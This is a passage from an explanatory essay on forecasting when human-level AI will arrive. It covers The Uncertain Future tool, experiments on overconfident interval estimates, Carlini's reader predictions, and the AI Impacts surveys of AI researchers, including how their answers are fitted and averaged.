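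The multiplier started at 1 in 2010 and grew gradually, so its effect is small in the early decades and large in the later ones. If its typical value is 2 by 2070, about 22.5 research-years pass in the 20 years to 2030, and about 87 in the 60 years to 2070.

The developers assumed that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand researchers working for a thousand years. That is hard to believe, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The visitor's speed-up also applied only to AI research. In the FAQ, the developers concede that better scientists might equally speed up the development of dangerous technologies, or of intelligence enhancement itself.

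### The end of business as usual

The last graph showed the probability that either AI or a catastrophe had ended business as usual. *A10 Math* again adds the two probabilities and subtracts their product. If faster research raises the probability of AI by 2030 from 45% to 48%, and the probability of catastrophe is 19%, the result is 48% + 19% − 9%, or 58%.

The 9% covers cases where the model produces both AI and a catastrophe by 2030, and the formula does not show which comes first. If the catastrophe comes first and stops research, the AI never arrives. The probability of getting AI by 2030 is therefore between 39% and 48%, depending on how often the catastrophe comes first. The order does not affect the 58%, because business as usual ends either way.

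### When the inputs go together

In The Uncertain Future's FAQ, the developers admit that a visitor's uncertainties about the different inputs are not independent. Their example is that brain-like AI will require more computing power and more neuroscience if programmers have to copy the brain neuron by neuron than if a coarse copy is enough.

Assuming independence can change the answer a great deal. If AI is possible in 100 imagined futures, with enough hardware by 2030 in 70 of them and enough neuroscience in 50, independence means that 35 have both. But the overlap could be as small as 20, if the neuroscience tends to succeed where the hardware falls short, or as large as 50, if the neuroscience suffices only in futures that also have the hardware. Multiplied by 0.9, these overlaps give a probability of brain-like AI between 18% and 45%, even though the visitor's three answers are the same.

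The developers' example makes the upper part of this range more plausible than the lower part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coarse copy of the brain is enough. The visitor gives 95% to the hardware and 80% to the neuroscience if it is, and 45% and 20% if it isn't. Her averages are still 70% and 50%, but the probability of both is now (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20) / 2, or 42.5%, and the probability of brain-like AI is 38%. An established way to split up a forecast is to ask for an estimate under each of several conditions and weight the estimates by how likely the conditions are. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how many conditions to use. The Uncertain Future could have handled this dependence with one more question about the level of detail, but it would have had to ask two of its other questions twice.

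Some uncertainty affects all the technologies at once. A visitor may be too optimistic about technology in general, or unsure how fast society as a whole will progress. The developers write that this shared uncertainty makes both very early AI and long stagnation more likely than their model shows.

The two effects come from different steps of the model. Very early AI needs several things to go well together. If hardware and neuroscience each have a 10% chance of being ready by some early date, and the two are independent, brain-like AI has a probability of 0.9%. If the 10% is instead an average between a fast world, where each has a 19% chance, and an equally likely slow world, where each has a 1% chance, the probability rises to 1.6%.

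Stagnation happens only if every route to AI fails. If brain-like AI and other AI each have a 70% chance of arriving by 2070, and the two are independent, the chance of getting neither by then is 9%. If each 70% is an average of 90% in a fast world and 50% in a slow one, that chance rises to 13%. This increase appears only when the model combines the two routes. Multiplying the conditions for brain-like AI cannot produce it, because positive correlation between those conditions raises the chance, in every year, that they all hold.

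### Does splitting a forecast help?

The developers gave two main reasons for splitting the question. The first was that it helps people find where they disagree. In an example from Rayhawk and colleagues, Bob and Jane disagree about AI, so they compare their answers and discuss the ones that differ. If Bob's 31.5% is the product of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and Jane's 6.3% is the product of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, they differ only in the last number and should talk about neuroscience, which they would not learn from comparing predicted dates alone.

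This method only works if the model includes a question about whatever its users disagree on. Bob and Jane could enter the same three numbers even though Bob thinks hardware and neuroscience will succeed or fail together and Jane thinks they are unrelated. Bob's beliefs would then imply a 45% chance and Jane's a 31.5% chance, but the site would show both of them 31.5%.

The second reason was accuracy, which psychologists have tested. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate ten quantities taken from almanacs and fact books. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied together. The table gives the typical factor by which estimates were off, where 2 means half or twice the true value.

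| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
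| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The researchers had predicted the gain on the large numbers, because people have poor intuitions about such numbers and can often avoid them by estimating the parts, but they had not predicted which way splitting would affect the small ones. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments. Splitting reduced the error on all nine problems with large and uncertain answers, but had no overall effect on the other six.

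MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the gain on the large numbers when they describe it as roughly 20-fold. That figure is the median difference between the error factors. Dividing the error factors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only three of the five gains were statistically significant individually.

The Argentine question shows how splitting can go wrong. People were as unsure about each part as about the total, and their errors were not independent. Multiplying estimates compounds errors that run in the same direction, so two estimates that are each 20% too high give a result that is 44% too high. The later *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. The same happens with probabilities, so a visitor to The Uncertain Future whose estimates for possibility, hardware and neuroscience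 are each a fifth too low would get 16% for brain-like AI instead of 31.5%.

These results support The Uncertain Future only in part. The computing power of the brain is the sort of huge, unfamiliar number that people estimate badly, and a visitor who can look up a trend in hardware prices knows more about that part of the question than about AI as a whole. But predicting when the brain will be sufficiently understood may be no easier than predicting when AI will arrive. The experiment also scored single estimates of facts that were already known, whereas the website produced probabilities for events decades away.

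*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) reports a more favorable figure from earlier research, which found that decomposition in general reduced forecasting errors by 35%. The paper itself covers series of past data, which a forecaster can split into a current level and a change, but no such series exists for the arrival of human-level AI.

The calculated result could also differ from a visitor's overall impression. According to the FAQ, at least one of the two must then be wrong. If the visitor had combined the parts badly in her head, she should trust the calculation. If her impression drew on information that the questions left out, it is less clear which number is better, and she should try to work out what that information was.

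This advice is sensible, and the bounds on dependence make it more precise. If a visitor's overall impression of brain-like AI in 2030 is 40% and the site shows 31.5%, she may believe that hardware and neuroscience are positively correlated, and she need not change anything. If her impression is 60%, correlation can't explain the difference, because she gave sufficient neuroscience only 50%, and brain-like AI can't be more likely than one of its requirements.

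### What became of the tool

Rayhawk and colleagues called The Uncertain Future an early trial project. They hoped to build a platform where many people could add variables, data and causal links to a shared model. The Singularity Institute's notes on the code list a grant proposal for improving the tool. In 2013, the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still recommended breaking uncertain forecasts into parts, but it described The Uncertain Future as "a simple toy model of this kind" and looked forward to more sophisticated models, like those in climate science.

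The same 2013 article lists eight developments that could speed up or slow down AI. The Uncertain Future had questions about four of them: the end of Moore's law, the collapse of society, advances in neuroscience, and human enhancement. It had no separate questions about quantum computing, a political race to build AI, a growing reluctance to build it, or the chance that each new discovery would take more effort than the last. The last three could easily affect both routes to AI at once.

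Even when browsers still ran Java applets, some of the site's features never worked in Internet Explorer or in Firefox on a Mac. On a later copy of the front page, which lists MIRI as the owner, visitors are still asked to install Java 6 or newer. In *my 20 year old java program is broken* (2017), the writer of a small Java simulation from 1997 says that browsers' security updates broke it and concludes that it needs rewriting for the modern web. Nobody seems to have rewritten The Uncertain Future, so running it still requires a workaround like the one riceissa described.

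The code is still available under a licence that lets anyone modify it. According to Ecosyste.ms, by January 2025 four users had bookmarked the public copy on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and one had made a copy to work on.

There is equally little evidence of how people used the tool. Rayhawk and colleagues mention "many users" but give no number. They presented their paper five months before the institute announced the release, so these users were presumably testers. In an online discussion of the tool, one person reported results of 70% for brain-like AI by 2070, about 90% for AI of any kind, and 48% for a catastrophe that would halt research. This person did not fully endorse the numbers because the questions seemed to simplify too much. Another gave up after about the sixth question, when the site stopped explaining what the values in the boxes meant.

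## What experiments show about the ranges people state

Every forecast from The Uncertain Future depended on the ranges its visitors entered, and later tools also rely on such ranges. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's stated ranges with the truth, mostly by asking about facts that people could look up but do not know by heart. The ranges are far too narrow. When people state 90% intervals, the true value typically falls inside only 30% to 60% of the time.

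This is overprecision, which differs from other mistakes also called overconfidence. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy describe a student who overestimates her quiz score, believing she answered five of ten questions correctly when she got three right. A forecaster may be modest about her own ability and pessimistic about the pace of AI, and still be overprecise.

### Alpert and Raiffa's students

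Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known experiments, with Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. They described the experiments in a 1969 draft, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2013 as *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. For each of ten unknown quantities, the students gave a median, the two quartiles and two extreme values.

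Alpert and Raiffa asked students for extreme low and high values, and described these extremes differently to different groups. According to Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, the truth fell outside the extremes 46% of the time when students gave the 1st and 99th percentiles, 40% when they gave the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles, 47% when they gave the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 38% when they gave "astonishingly" low and high values.

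True values should have fallen outside the first group's ranges 2% of the time and outside the second group's one time in 500. On a bell curve, a 99.8% range is about a third wider than a 98% range, so the second group should have given noticeably wider ranges, but the results suggest that theirs were hardly any wider.

Alpert and Raiffa then tested whether feedback helps. Three further groups answered ten questions, received a long explanation of their results and an appeal to spread out their extreme values, and then answered ten new questions. Two groups came from the business school and the third from a decision analysis course for students of other departments.

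| Result | Correct rate | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, truth inside 50% range | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| Business students, truth outside 98% range | 2% | 39% | 23% |
| Other course, truth inside 50% range | 50% | 36% | 43% |
| Other course, truth outside 98% range | 2% | 21% | 9% |

The feedback roughly halved the number of surprises, but even the better group was surprised more than four times as often as it should have been.

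If people's errors follow a bell curve around their medians, a 50% range that contains the truth 33% of the time is about 63% as wide as it needs to be. A 98% range that contains it 61% of the time is only 37% as wide as it needs to be. The business students were therefore much worse at judging the extremes than the quartiles, which seems to support SHELF's practice of asking for quartiles and calculating the tails. On these averages, 98% ranges calculated from a bell curve through the students' quartiles should have missed the truth about 14% of the time, while the 98% ranges they stated missed it 39% of the time.

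Alpert and Raiffa tried something similar without success, fitting beta distributions to the quartiles that a few students had given for proportions, such as the share of students who prefer bourbon to Scotch. The extremes of the fitted curves missed the true value as often as the extremes the students had stated. The test was small, but it suggests that fitting a curve does not reliably correct the tails when the quartiles are also too close together.

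Telling people to check their quartiles can backfire. Hession and McCarthy asked 37 graduate students about 55 quantities and urged them to make sure that the middle range held half the probability. Most of those who then changed their range narrowed it. Only 25% of the true values fell inside the final ranges.

### Forecasts and experts

Almanac questions are an odd test of forecasting because their answers are already known. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) asked 31 people about 14 future quantities, such as the level of the US consumer price index in December 1970. Each question came with historical data, which for the price index meant every quarterly figure from 1962 to June 1970. The outcomes still fell outside people's 98% ranges 42% of the time. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, a range from the lowest to the highest value in the data provided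 would have contained the outcome for 11 of the 14 questions.

Expertise makes ranges more informative but does not seem to make them better calibrated. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and inexperienced on the other. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the truth about as often as the novices' ranges did, and experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

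Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked forecasters for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the next day's high temperature. The temperature fell outside the range 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another, close to the expected 25%. Forecasters did worse in a study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, in which they predicted temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate from the combined results that about 30% of outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 98% ranges, when only 2% should have. Skill at forecasting the next day's temperature may not carry over to forecasts a few days ahead.

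### One range or two separate ends

How people are asked for a range makes a large difference to how often it contains the truth. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked questions such as when the first hot air balloon flew. Some people gave a range that they were supposed to be 80% sure contained the answer. Others answered two separate questions, giving one value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods ask for an 80% interval, but the answer fell inside 39% of the ranges given the first way and 57% of those given the second way.

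Soll and Klayman suggest that a person who thinks about each end of a range separately searches her memory twice and finds more evidence. She looks for reasons why the balloon flight might have been early when she sets the low end, and why it might have been late when she sets the high end. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a similar test by Teigen and Jørgensen, in which one group stated whole ranges, a second stated only lower ends, and a third stated only upper ends. The ends stated by the second and third groups were further apart than the ends of the whole ranges.

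Part of the overconfidence in such experiments may come from random variation in the width of people's ranges. Suppose someone's 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79% instead of 90%. Soll and Klayman found that this effect contributed to overconfidence but was not the main cause. The ranges were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% of the width needed for good calibration.

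### What the percentage means to people

O'Hagan's taxi question suggested that people hardly distinguish "95% confident" from "almost sure". Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen tested this directly by asking for ranges at high and low levels of confidence, expressed in numbers or words. The ranges were much the same width at each level, so people were badly overconfident when asked for 90% ranges and less so when asked for 50% ranges.

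Teigen and Jørgensen also asked people how likely their own 90% ranges were to contain the true value. Some put the probability at about 50%, which was still too high but much closer to the actual rate. People seem to choose a range that feels informative, and the requested percentage has little influence on that choice.

But people don't always doubt their ranges when they get the chance. In a study too small to be conclusive, Gordon Pitz had six people divide the possible values of a quantity into three parts they considered equally likely, and a few days later offered them bets on the parts. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, although the true value usually falls there less than a third of the time.

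If a user who enters a "90% interval" is only 50% sure of it, the standard deviation a tool calculates from it is 41% of what it should be.

### Producing a range and judging one

Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin had participants state a range for an unknown quantity in one task and, in another, judge the probability that the quantity lay inside a range they were shown. Participants showed the usual overconfidence when they stated ranges, but almost none when they judged them.

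The three psychologists attribute this to how people use small samples from memory. Someone guessing a city's population may recall a few comparable cities and use the spread of their populations as her range. If she recalls four cities and her range runs from the smallest to the largest, the probability that a fifth city from the same group falls inside it is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1), or 60%. She would need to recall 19 cities to reach 90%. Judging a given range is easier because she only has to notice what share of the cities she remembers falls inside it. That share is correct on average, however few cities she recalls.

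Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe a related comparison in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group stated 10th or 90th percentiles. The outcomes it called 10% likely happened 24% of the time. Another group saw the first group's median answers and stated the odds that each one was above the true value. This group gave the outcomes it judged less likely an average probability of 34%, and they happened 26% of the time. The second group was therefore slightly underconfident about nearly the same values.

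Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared five question formats, each with seven to nine students answering questions about 20 quantities. In two formats, students supplied values for given percentiles or odds. In the other three, the researchers supplied five values for each quantity, such as 25 million for the population of Canada, and students judged how likely the true value was to exceed each one.

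| Students supplied | Truth inside 50% range | Truth outside 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| Values for given percentiles | 42% | 34% |
| Values for given odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities for given values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds for given values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 20% |

Students who supplied probabilities or ordinary odds did far better than those who supplied values. However, the researchers had to choose the five values, which gave the students a hint about where the truth might lie. For example, few people who are asked only about populations between 15 and 35 million will conclude that Canada has 80 million people.

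### Anchors and the order of the questions

Tversky and Kahneman explained narrow ranges by *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65, even though the number was obviously irrelevant to the question.

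If people set the ends of a range by adjusting their best guess, asking for the best guess first should make the range narrower. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) tested this prediction and found that people who first wrote down a best guess were, if anything, less overconfident. In Selvidge's study, true values fell outside the stated extremes less often when people gave the median and quartiles first (8%) than when they gave the extremes first (16%). *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* compared giving the best guess first with giving it last, in three experiments with 550 participants in total, and found no effect on the calibration of the ranges.

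SHELF asks for the extremes first, partly so that the expert does not cling to a best guess, but there is little experimental support for this reason. A facilitator may have other good reasons to use that order, such as making the expert consider unusual outcomes. There is much stronger evidence that people anchor on numbers someone else supplies. This matters for websites because visitors see default values and other people's forecasts before they enter their own.

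Pitz proposed another explanation, that people solve a hard estimation problem in steps and, to save effort, treat the result of each step as certain when they begin the next. To estimate when AI will arrive, someone might first settle on how much computing power it needs and then ask only when that much will be affordable. Their final range would reflect their doubts about prices but not about the computing power needed.

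Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, distinguish variation in the world from a person's lack of knowledge about that variation. Someone who estimates daily temperatures in an unfamiliar city has to allow both for warm and cold days and for not knowing the city's climate. In the paper's experiments, people's distributions were about as spread out as the real outcomes. People were aware of their own ignorance but didn't widen their distributions further to allow for it. This is much like the error Pitz described, since people again leave out a doubt they could have named if asked.

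### Bins, graphs and a fourth question

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge developed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). The researcher divides all possible values into bins, and people give a probability for each bin so that the total is 100%. The researcher then calculates a 90% range from the answers. This resembles the chips-in-bins method, except that people type percentages.

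In his dissertation, Haran had the same people answer in several ways. Their ranges from SPIES contained the truth significantly more often than either their 90% intervals or the ranges between their 5th and 95th percentiles. The advantage persisted when he changed the number of bins and the range they covered. People who had used SPIES also stated better ordinary 90% intervals afterwards.

Some of this gain may come from people's habit of putting some probability in every bin, which O'Hagan observed in his medal question. A person who spreads her probability evenly over ten bins from 0 to 100 has a 90% range of 5 to 95, which contains most true values even if she knows nothing about the subject.

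Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the method as promising but argue that earlier experiments measured confidence differently with and without the bins. In their own experiments, people predicted outcomes such as the results of sports games. Some filled in a full distribution, and everyone then answered the same questions about their confidence. To the researchers' surprise, filling in the distribution usually made people more overconfident, perhaps because it reminded them of why they had made their prediction.

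The two findings are compatible because Haran measured the range calculated from the bins, while Hu and Simmons measured how sure people felt afterwards. A forecasting tool uses the calculated range, so it may well benefit from bins even if its users end up feeling more certain.

Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild tested graphical entry by showing people 100 numbers in quick succession and then asking about them. Some people answered direct questions about averages and percentiles, while others drew the whole distribution by stacking markers over the values. Percentiles calculated from the drawings were more accurate than the direct answers. Because everyone had seen all the data, the experiment shows that a graph helps people report a distribution they have in mind, but not whether it makes them notice what they don't know.

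The *four-step* question uses people's doubts about their own ranges. It asks for a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, without naming a percentage, and then asks how confident the person is that the truth lies between the two ends. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried it with epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. When they converted the answers to 80% ranges, the truth fell inside about 68% of the time. That is still too low, but far better than the 39% for Soll and Klayman's single ranges, although the questions and the people were different.

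The conversion again depends on the rule used. If an expert is 60% confident in a range that extends ten years either side of her best guess, a simple proportional rule gives an 80% range of 13.3 years either side, while assuming a bell curve gives 15.2.

### Training and second guesses

Training people for longer than Alpert and Raiffa did improves their ranges further. Schaefer and Borcherding gave 22 students four sessions with detailed feedback, and the share of true values outside their 98% ranges fell from 39% to 12%. In a second method, the students expressed what they knew about a proportion as an imaginary sample, for example "as if I had asked 20 people and 8 had said yes". They found this hard, and at first 50% of true values fell outside their ranges, but by the end 6% did.

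Pickhardt and Wallace had less success. One of their groups went from 32% to 20% in five sessions, and another from 46% to 24% in six. Giving students course credit for good answers made no difference.

Training has also improved real forecasts. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, by 6% to 11%. But these forecasters gave probabilities for events, so the result doesn't show how much the training would have widened their ranges.

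*AI Calibration Training* is an online game that applies the same idea to AI. Players give 90% intervals for facts about computing power, costs, benchmarks and dates. They earn points for ranges that contain the true value, with a bonus for narrow ranges, and lose points for misses in proportion to their distance from the true value.

A player cannot learn much about her calibration from a short game. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten questions right. Even 100 questions may not be enough. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' simulation of yes-or-no questions, a person who said 80% when she should have said 70%, and 20% when she should have said 35%, could look perfectly calibrated as often as half the time.

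Another remedy is to ask the same person twice and average her answers. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that a second guess made immediately helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person. A second guess made three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because people had forgotten how they reached the first one. Averaging makes the best guess more accurate but doesn't widen the range. A tool could use the gap between the two guesses to warn users that their range is too narrow. If a user says 2035 in March and 2050 in April without learning anything new, a 90% interval of 2032 to 2040 was too narrow.

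### What a website can build in

Several of these remedies need only a change to the form. Designers can ask for the lower and upper ends on separate screens, or show a few dates and ask how likely the event is by each one. They can ask users how much they trust the range they entered and widen the curve if the answer is below 90%. They can also hide other people's forecasts until users have entered their own.

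Hiding other forecasts also hides their disagreement, which is evidence of how little anyone knows. The early user of The Uncertain Future who widened his range to cover nearly all the experts probably improved it. If the tool showed the experts' forecasts only after the first entry and then allowed a revision, visitors could still learn from them without being influenced in their first best guess. Brown also got better results by combining people's forecasts. Averaging their probability densities worked best, and only four of the 31 participants scored better than the combined forecast.

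A website could also widen every user's range automatically. If 90% intervals typically contain the truth only half the time, they should be about 2.4 times as wide, assuming a bell curve. This may be a sensible correction for dates a few years apart. But for a range of 5 to 500 years with a median of 50, the same correction on a logarithmic scale gives a range that no user would recognise as her belief, from about nine weeks to nearly 14,000 years. It also raises the mean of the lognormal from 133 years to about 17,000.

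Lichtenstein and colleagues also object to such automatic corrections in principle and would rather train people. Numbers adjusted one at a time may no longer obey the rules of probability; for instance, the probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. An expert who knows that someone will widen her ranges may also narrow them in advance.

The case for correcting ranges that are too narrow is strongest for tools that multiply several uncertain quantities. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a criticism of the Rasmussen report, a study of nuclear power safety that assumed lognormal distributions with 5th and 95th percentiles at each level of its analysis. They warn that if each of these distributions is too narrow, the errors compound. With independent inputs, the result is too narrow by the same proportion as the inputs on a logarithmic scale, but the gap is much larger in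 ordinary numbers. Suppose the correct 90% interval for one input spans a factor of 44, and the user's standard deviation on that scale is 40% of the correct one. Her interval then spans a factor of 4.5. For the product of three such inputs, the correct interval spans a factor of about 700, and the calculated one a factor of 14.

### Carlini's readers

In November 2024, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half of the questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) were yes-or-no questions that asked for a probability, and the other half asked for a 90% interval. Readers could sign up for an email each January from 2026 to 2030 reminding them of their predictions.

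Carlini (2025) concluded in *AI forecasting retrospective* that his readers were overconfident, even though it was still too early in February 2025 to grade their answers. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have entered 0 to 100 to be certain of being right, but their ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no percentage lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers must therefore be wrong, whatever happens.

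If three readers give ranges of 50 to 70, 75 to 90 and 95 to 99, at most one range can contain the true value, so their hit rate on this question cannot exceed 33%. One such question does not prove that a group is badly calibrated, because the readers might do better on others. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on all of his questions, both among people who expected AI to take over most jobs and among those who thought it would never be useful.

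This evidence is available before the outcome is known, but it applies only to the group. It can't show which readers were overconfident, and some of those with narrow ranges may have known more. It also can't detect overconfidence that everyone shares. If all the readers had entered 60 to 70, their ranges would have been identical, but all of them could still have missed the outcome.

None of the deadlines had passed by October 2026, but the answer to the programming question already seems to be heading towards the top of the scale. Carlini noted in his retrospective that OpenAI's o3 model, announced after he had published the questions, would probably score above 90%. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest's world finals, one more than the best human team. One of the models was experimental, so the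 result may not count as off-the-shelf. Still, the answer is the best result so far, which can only go up, so readers whose ranges ended well below 90% have probably missed it.

### From almanac questions to distant decades

One problem with using the 50% hit rate of laboratory 90% intervals to correct forecasts of AI is that the rate depends heavily on the questions, and nobody knows which of the sets tested most resembles a question about AI in 2060. Alpert and Raiffa's students had 39% to 46% surprises on most sets of ten questions, but only 17% on the two questions about their fellow students' preferences. Pitz found that 23% of true values fell in the middle third of people's distributions for the populations of countries, and 47% for the ages of famous people, about whom they presumably knew more. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn that researchers who use only a few questions may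 happen to pick misleading ones.

The little evidence on distance in time suggests that distant forecasts are worse. In a factory simulation by Pickhardt and Wallace, 32 students predicted events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The outcomes fell outside their 98% ranges 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two days and 32% at three. Students widened their ranges for the later days if they noticed that they knew less, but evidently not by enough. Three days of a game are weak evidence about 30 years of technology, but the result fits Pitz's explanation, since a longer forecast has more steps whose uncertainty people can forget.

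People who forecast the long-term future also lack feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that plenty of practice with immediate, clear feedback reduces overconfidence, but that people rarely get it in life. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2050 may make that forecast dozens of times before she learns anything about its accuracy, and by then the tools and the people will have changed.

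Even a large set of AI forecasts with known outcomes would be a weaker test than its size suggests, because the errors are likely to be related. In an almanac quiz, a mistake about the population of Canada has little to do with a mistake about the first balloon flight. But if AI advances faster than one of Carlini's readers expects, her ranges for programming contests, mathematical proofs and the value of AI companies will probably all be too low. She could then miss fifteen ranges because of one wrong belief about the pace of progress, or get fifteen right because of one lucky guess.

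## Surveys of AI researchers that ask for three points

Nicholas Carlini's readers gave narrow ranges that contradicted one another, and AI researchers disagree just as widely about when machines will surpass people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed these researchers since 2016. It turns each person's answers into a distribution and averages the distributions into one forecast. The forecast date depends slightly on the curve AI Impacts fits and much more on how it words the question.

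### From three answers to one curve

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts invited people who had published the year before in a leading AI journal or at one of five leading conferences, and offered them $50. Of those it reached, 2,778 (15%) answered. Each received a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short, and 1,714 answered the main one.

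That question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider whether such machines would be feasible, even if no one adopted them.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they would put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last date was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.) Both forms yield three points on a cumulative curve, and AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them. Its density is

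f(t) = t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape, θ sets the scale, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. If k is 1, the chance of arrival in the coming year stays the same for as long as the event has not happened. If k is larger, the curve has a hump. The curve starts on the date of the survey, so unlike the lognormals in The Uncertain Future it puts no probability in the past.

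Like other two-parameter curves, the gamma usually misses at least one of the three points. AI Impacts chooses k and θ by the same least-squares rule as SHELF. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers. Among people who gave years, the median answers were 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these medians closely, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at 5, 20 and 50 years.

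Other answers fit badly. One respondent considered an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, because the fitting rule matched the respondent's other two points exactly and ignored this one. Adamczewski estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

AI Impacts combines the curves by taking the mean of everyone's cumulative probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year when this mean reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes this date as the median of an equal mixture of all the fitted distributions.

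Averaging the dates themselves would not work, because some people wrote "never", which AI Impacts replaced with 100 million years. The average 50% date for automating all occupations was about 784,000 years away, presumably because of such answers. When AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, a person who wrote "never" contributes roughly zero in every year that matters, whether "never" is replaced with 100 million years or a billion.

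### Years or probabilities

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years should give consistent answers whether asked for years or for probabilities. But in 2023 the average curve reached 50% after 17 years for people who gave years, and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. The median answers already differ before anyone fits a curve.

| Question | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
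|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations automatable | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

AI Impacts found the same effect in its earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

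The laboratory experiments give some reason to prefer asking for probabilities, since people were better calibrated when they judged values supplied by researchers than when they produced their own. But those experiments tested whether ranges were wide enough, and the problem here is that one form of the question gives later dates than the other. The supplied dates may also influence people. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may think of 10 years as very soon and 40 as a long time, although AI Impacts chose the numbers for convenience.

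### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked another 774 people in 2023 when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average curve reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for the question about tasks.

The order of these dates is puzzling. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to take over every occupation. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first, because some tasks are not part of any occupation.

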